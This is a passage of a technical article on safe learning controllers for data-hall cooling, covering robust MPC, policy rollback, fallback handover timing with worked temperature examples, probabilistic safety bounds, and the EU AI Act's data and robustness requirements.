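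Jing and Nakahira tested the method in a small driving simulation. The data came from drivers who braked harder on slippery roads, but no sensor recorded how slippery the road was. The aim was at least an 80% chance of obeying the speed limits over ten steps. The new method achieved this, while an existing method that relied on the log's raw statistics did not. However, the researchers gave their method unbiased values of Q, so the test doesn't show how well it would work with values estimated from a log.

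### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

*Distributionally robust* control takes into account that a record is only a sample. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data*, apply it to a controller that starts with almost no experience of its system. The controller learns a model and records its prediction errors R. It then requires each planned action to satisfy

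P′( g(s, a, R) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − η

for every distribution P′ of errors within a distance ε of the recorded one. Here η is the permitted risk of a breach.

The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average amount by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kandel and Moura use the radius

ε = C · √( (2/n) · ln(1/(1 − β)) ),

where n is the number of recorded errors, C reflects how widely they vary, and β is the desired probability that the true distribution lies within the radius. With C = 1 °C and β = 95%, the radius is 0.24 °C for 100 errors and 0.024 °C for 10,000.

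The extra safety margin can be much larger than the radius, because the worst distribution only has to move a share η of the probability past the limit for a breach to have probability η. A margin of ε/η beyond the largest recorded error is always enough to prevent this. With η = 5%, that margin is 4.9 °C for 100 recorded errors and 0.49 °C for 10,000. The controller therefore starts cautiously and can operate closer to its limits as it collects data. Kandel and Moura applied the method to models of battery charging and of a vehicle avoiding obstacles.

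The radius allows for a small sample but not for a change in the hall. If clogged filters raise every error by 0.8 °C, the new distribution is 0.8 °C away from the old one and outside both radii. A long log from before the change increases the risk because it gives the controller the smallest margin.

### Returning to an earlier policy

In a controller that keeps learning, the fault may come from a bad update and not from the hall. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, save earlier versions of the policy so that the program can restore one. After every 30 training episodes, the program runs the current policy for 20 more episodes and compares their rewards with those of each saved version:

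ρ = (number of pairs in which the current policy earned more) / (20 × 20).

Two equally good policies would have a ρ of about 0.5. If ρ falls below 0.1 for any saved version, the program restores the version with the lowest ρ, the one that most clearly beat the current policy.

In tests on six simulated robot tasks with randomly altered training settings, restoring earlier versions improved the results of DDPG, the algorithm that failed on fixed logs, in five tasks. It made no significant difference to TD3, a more stable algorithm. In a separate pole-balancing test, thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best results, so the exact threshold may not matter much.

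This method is too slow to replace an alarm. If each episode in the data hall is a day, the evaluation alone takes 20 days. The formula also uses only which reward is higher and ignores the size of the difference. Dasagi and colleagues consider this an advantage because unusual rewards can't distort the result, but it means a shutdown on one of the 20 days lowers ρ by at most 0.05, however much damage it does.

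Switching back to an earlier policy also does not fix a problem caused by clogged filters. The earlier policy's good scores date from when the filters were clean, and it may now perform worse than the policy it replaces.

### Handing over in time

An alarm helps only if the fallback controller can still recover from the state it receives. Suppose an aisle has a limit of 30 °C and is at 24 °C when several cooling units fail, just after a sensor reading. The aisle then warms by r = 0.3 °C a minute, and the next reading comes after τ = 5 minutes. If the fallback takes over, it orders full fan speed on the remaining units, but this has no effect for d = 2 minutes. The extra cooling then rises linearly over L = 5 minutes to F = 0.5 °C a minute, at which point the aisle cools by a net 0.2 °C a minute.

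The aisle keeps warming until the extra cooling matches r. If the software hands over when a reading exceeds a set temperature, that temperature must be no higher than

T = limit − r(τ + d) − r²L / (2F).

The second term is the warming during the wait for a reading and the fan delay, and the third is the warming while the cooling builds up. Here T = 30 − 2.1 − 0.45 = 27.45 °C. The table compares several triggers, assuming that the model keeps predicting no change in temperature and that there is no sensor noise.

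| Trigger | Temperature at handover | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 1.0 °C | 25.5 °C | 26.6 °C |
| CUSUM, h = 1.6 °C | 27.0 °C | 28.1 °C |
| Reading above 27.4 °C | 28.5 °C | 29.6 °C |
| Reading above 29 °C | 30.0 °C | 31.1 °C |

The aisle overheats even with a trigger at 29 °C, one degree below the limit. The prediction-error alarms leave a larger margin, though the less sensitive one loses 1.5 °C of it because it needs a second reading.

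The right handover temperature depends on figures that may be out of date. If new servers raise the heating rate to 0.4 °C a minute, the handover has to happen by 26.4 °C. Above 0.5 °C a minute, full fan speed can't stop the warming, and the operator has to reduce the server load. Clogged filters have a similar effect because they lower F. The change that triggers the alarm can therefore also weaken the fallback, even if the fallback has worked for years.

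Equipment may also fail to carry out the fallback's commands. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the probability Fₖ(s) that a controller reaches a failure state within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise

Fₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · Fₖ₋₁(s′),

summed over the possible next states s′. The states where this probability is below a chosen threshold form a safe set of starting points. Engineers could calculate the set for the fallback and hand over before the hall leaves it.

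Suppose each fan command has an independent 10% chance of failing, and the fallback repeats the command every five minutes. Each failure warms the aisle by 1.5 °C, and the aisle overheats at 30 °C. After a handover at 25.5 °C, it overheats only if three commands in a row fail, which has a probability of 0.1%. The probability is 1% for a handover at 27.0 °C and 10% for one at 28.5 °C. If the operator accepts a risk of up to 5%, the handover at 28.5 °C is too late, even though reliable fans would have kept the aisle below 30 °C.

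A real hall has infinitely many possible states, so Bacci and Parker group them into ranges and calculate an upper bound for each group. They tested the method on a pole-balancing task and a pendulum. The method requires a known model of the environment, and a model fitted to an outdated record could classify states as safe when they no longer are.

Handing over control too readily also reduces the energy saving, because each false alarm loses some of it, and operators may respond to frequent false alarms by raising the threshold. Returning control to the learned controller needs a separate rule. If control returns as soon as the temperature looks normal, the same fault can start the cycle again.

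### What the EU AI Act requires

For systems the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes as high-risk, Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the setting in which the system will operate, to the extent that its purpose requires. A log from a hall in a mild climate might therefore be inadequate for a controller in a hot climate.

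Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn in service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls these effects feedback loops, and developers must take suitable measures against any that remain. This would apply to a high-risk controller that learns from a growing record. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans for robustness, but doesn't prescribe a particular kind of fallback. Neither article sets a numerical standard for coverage or for how quickly a system must detect a change.

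These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by 12 or 16 months, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same dates in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

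Whether a cooling controller counts as high-risk depends on its role. As adopted, Annex III includes AI that is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. A system that protects servers from overheating might qualify, while one that only saves electricity within limits that other equipment enforces might not.
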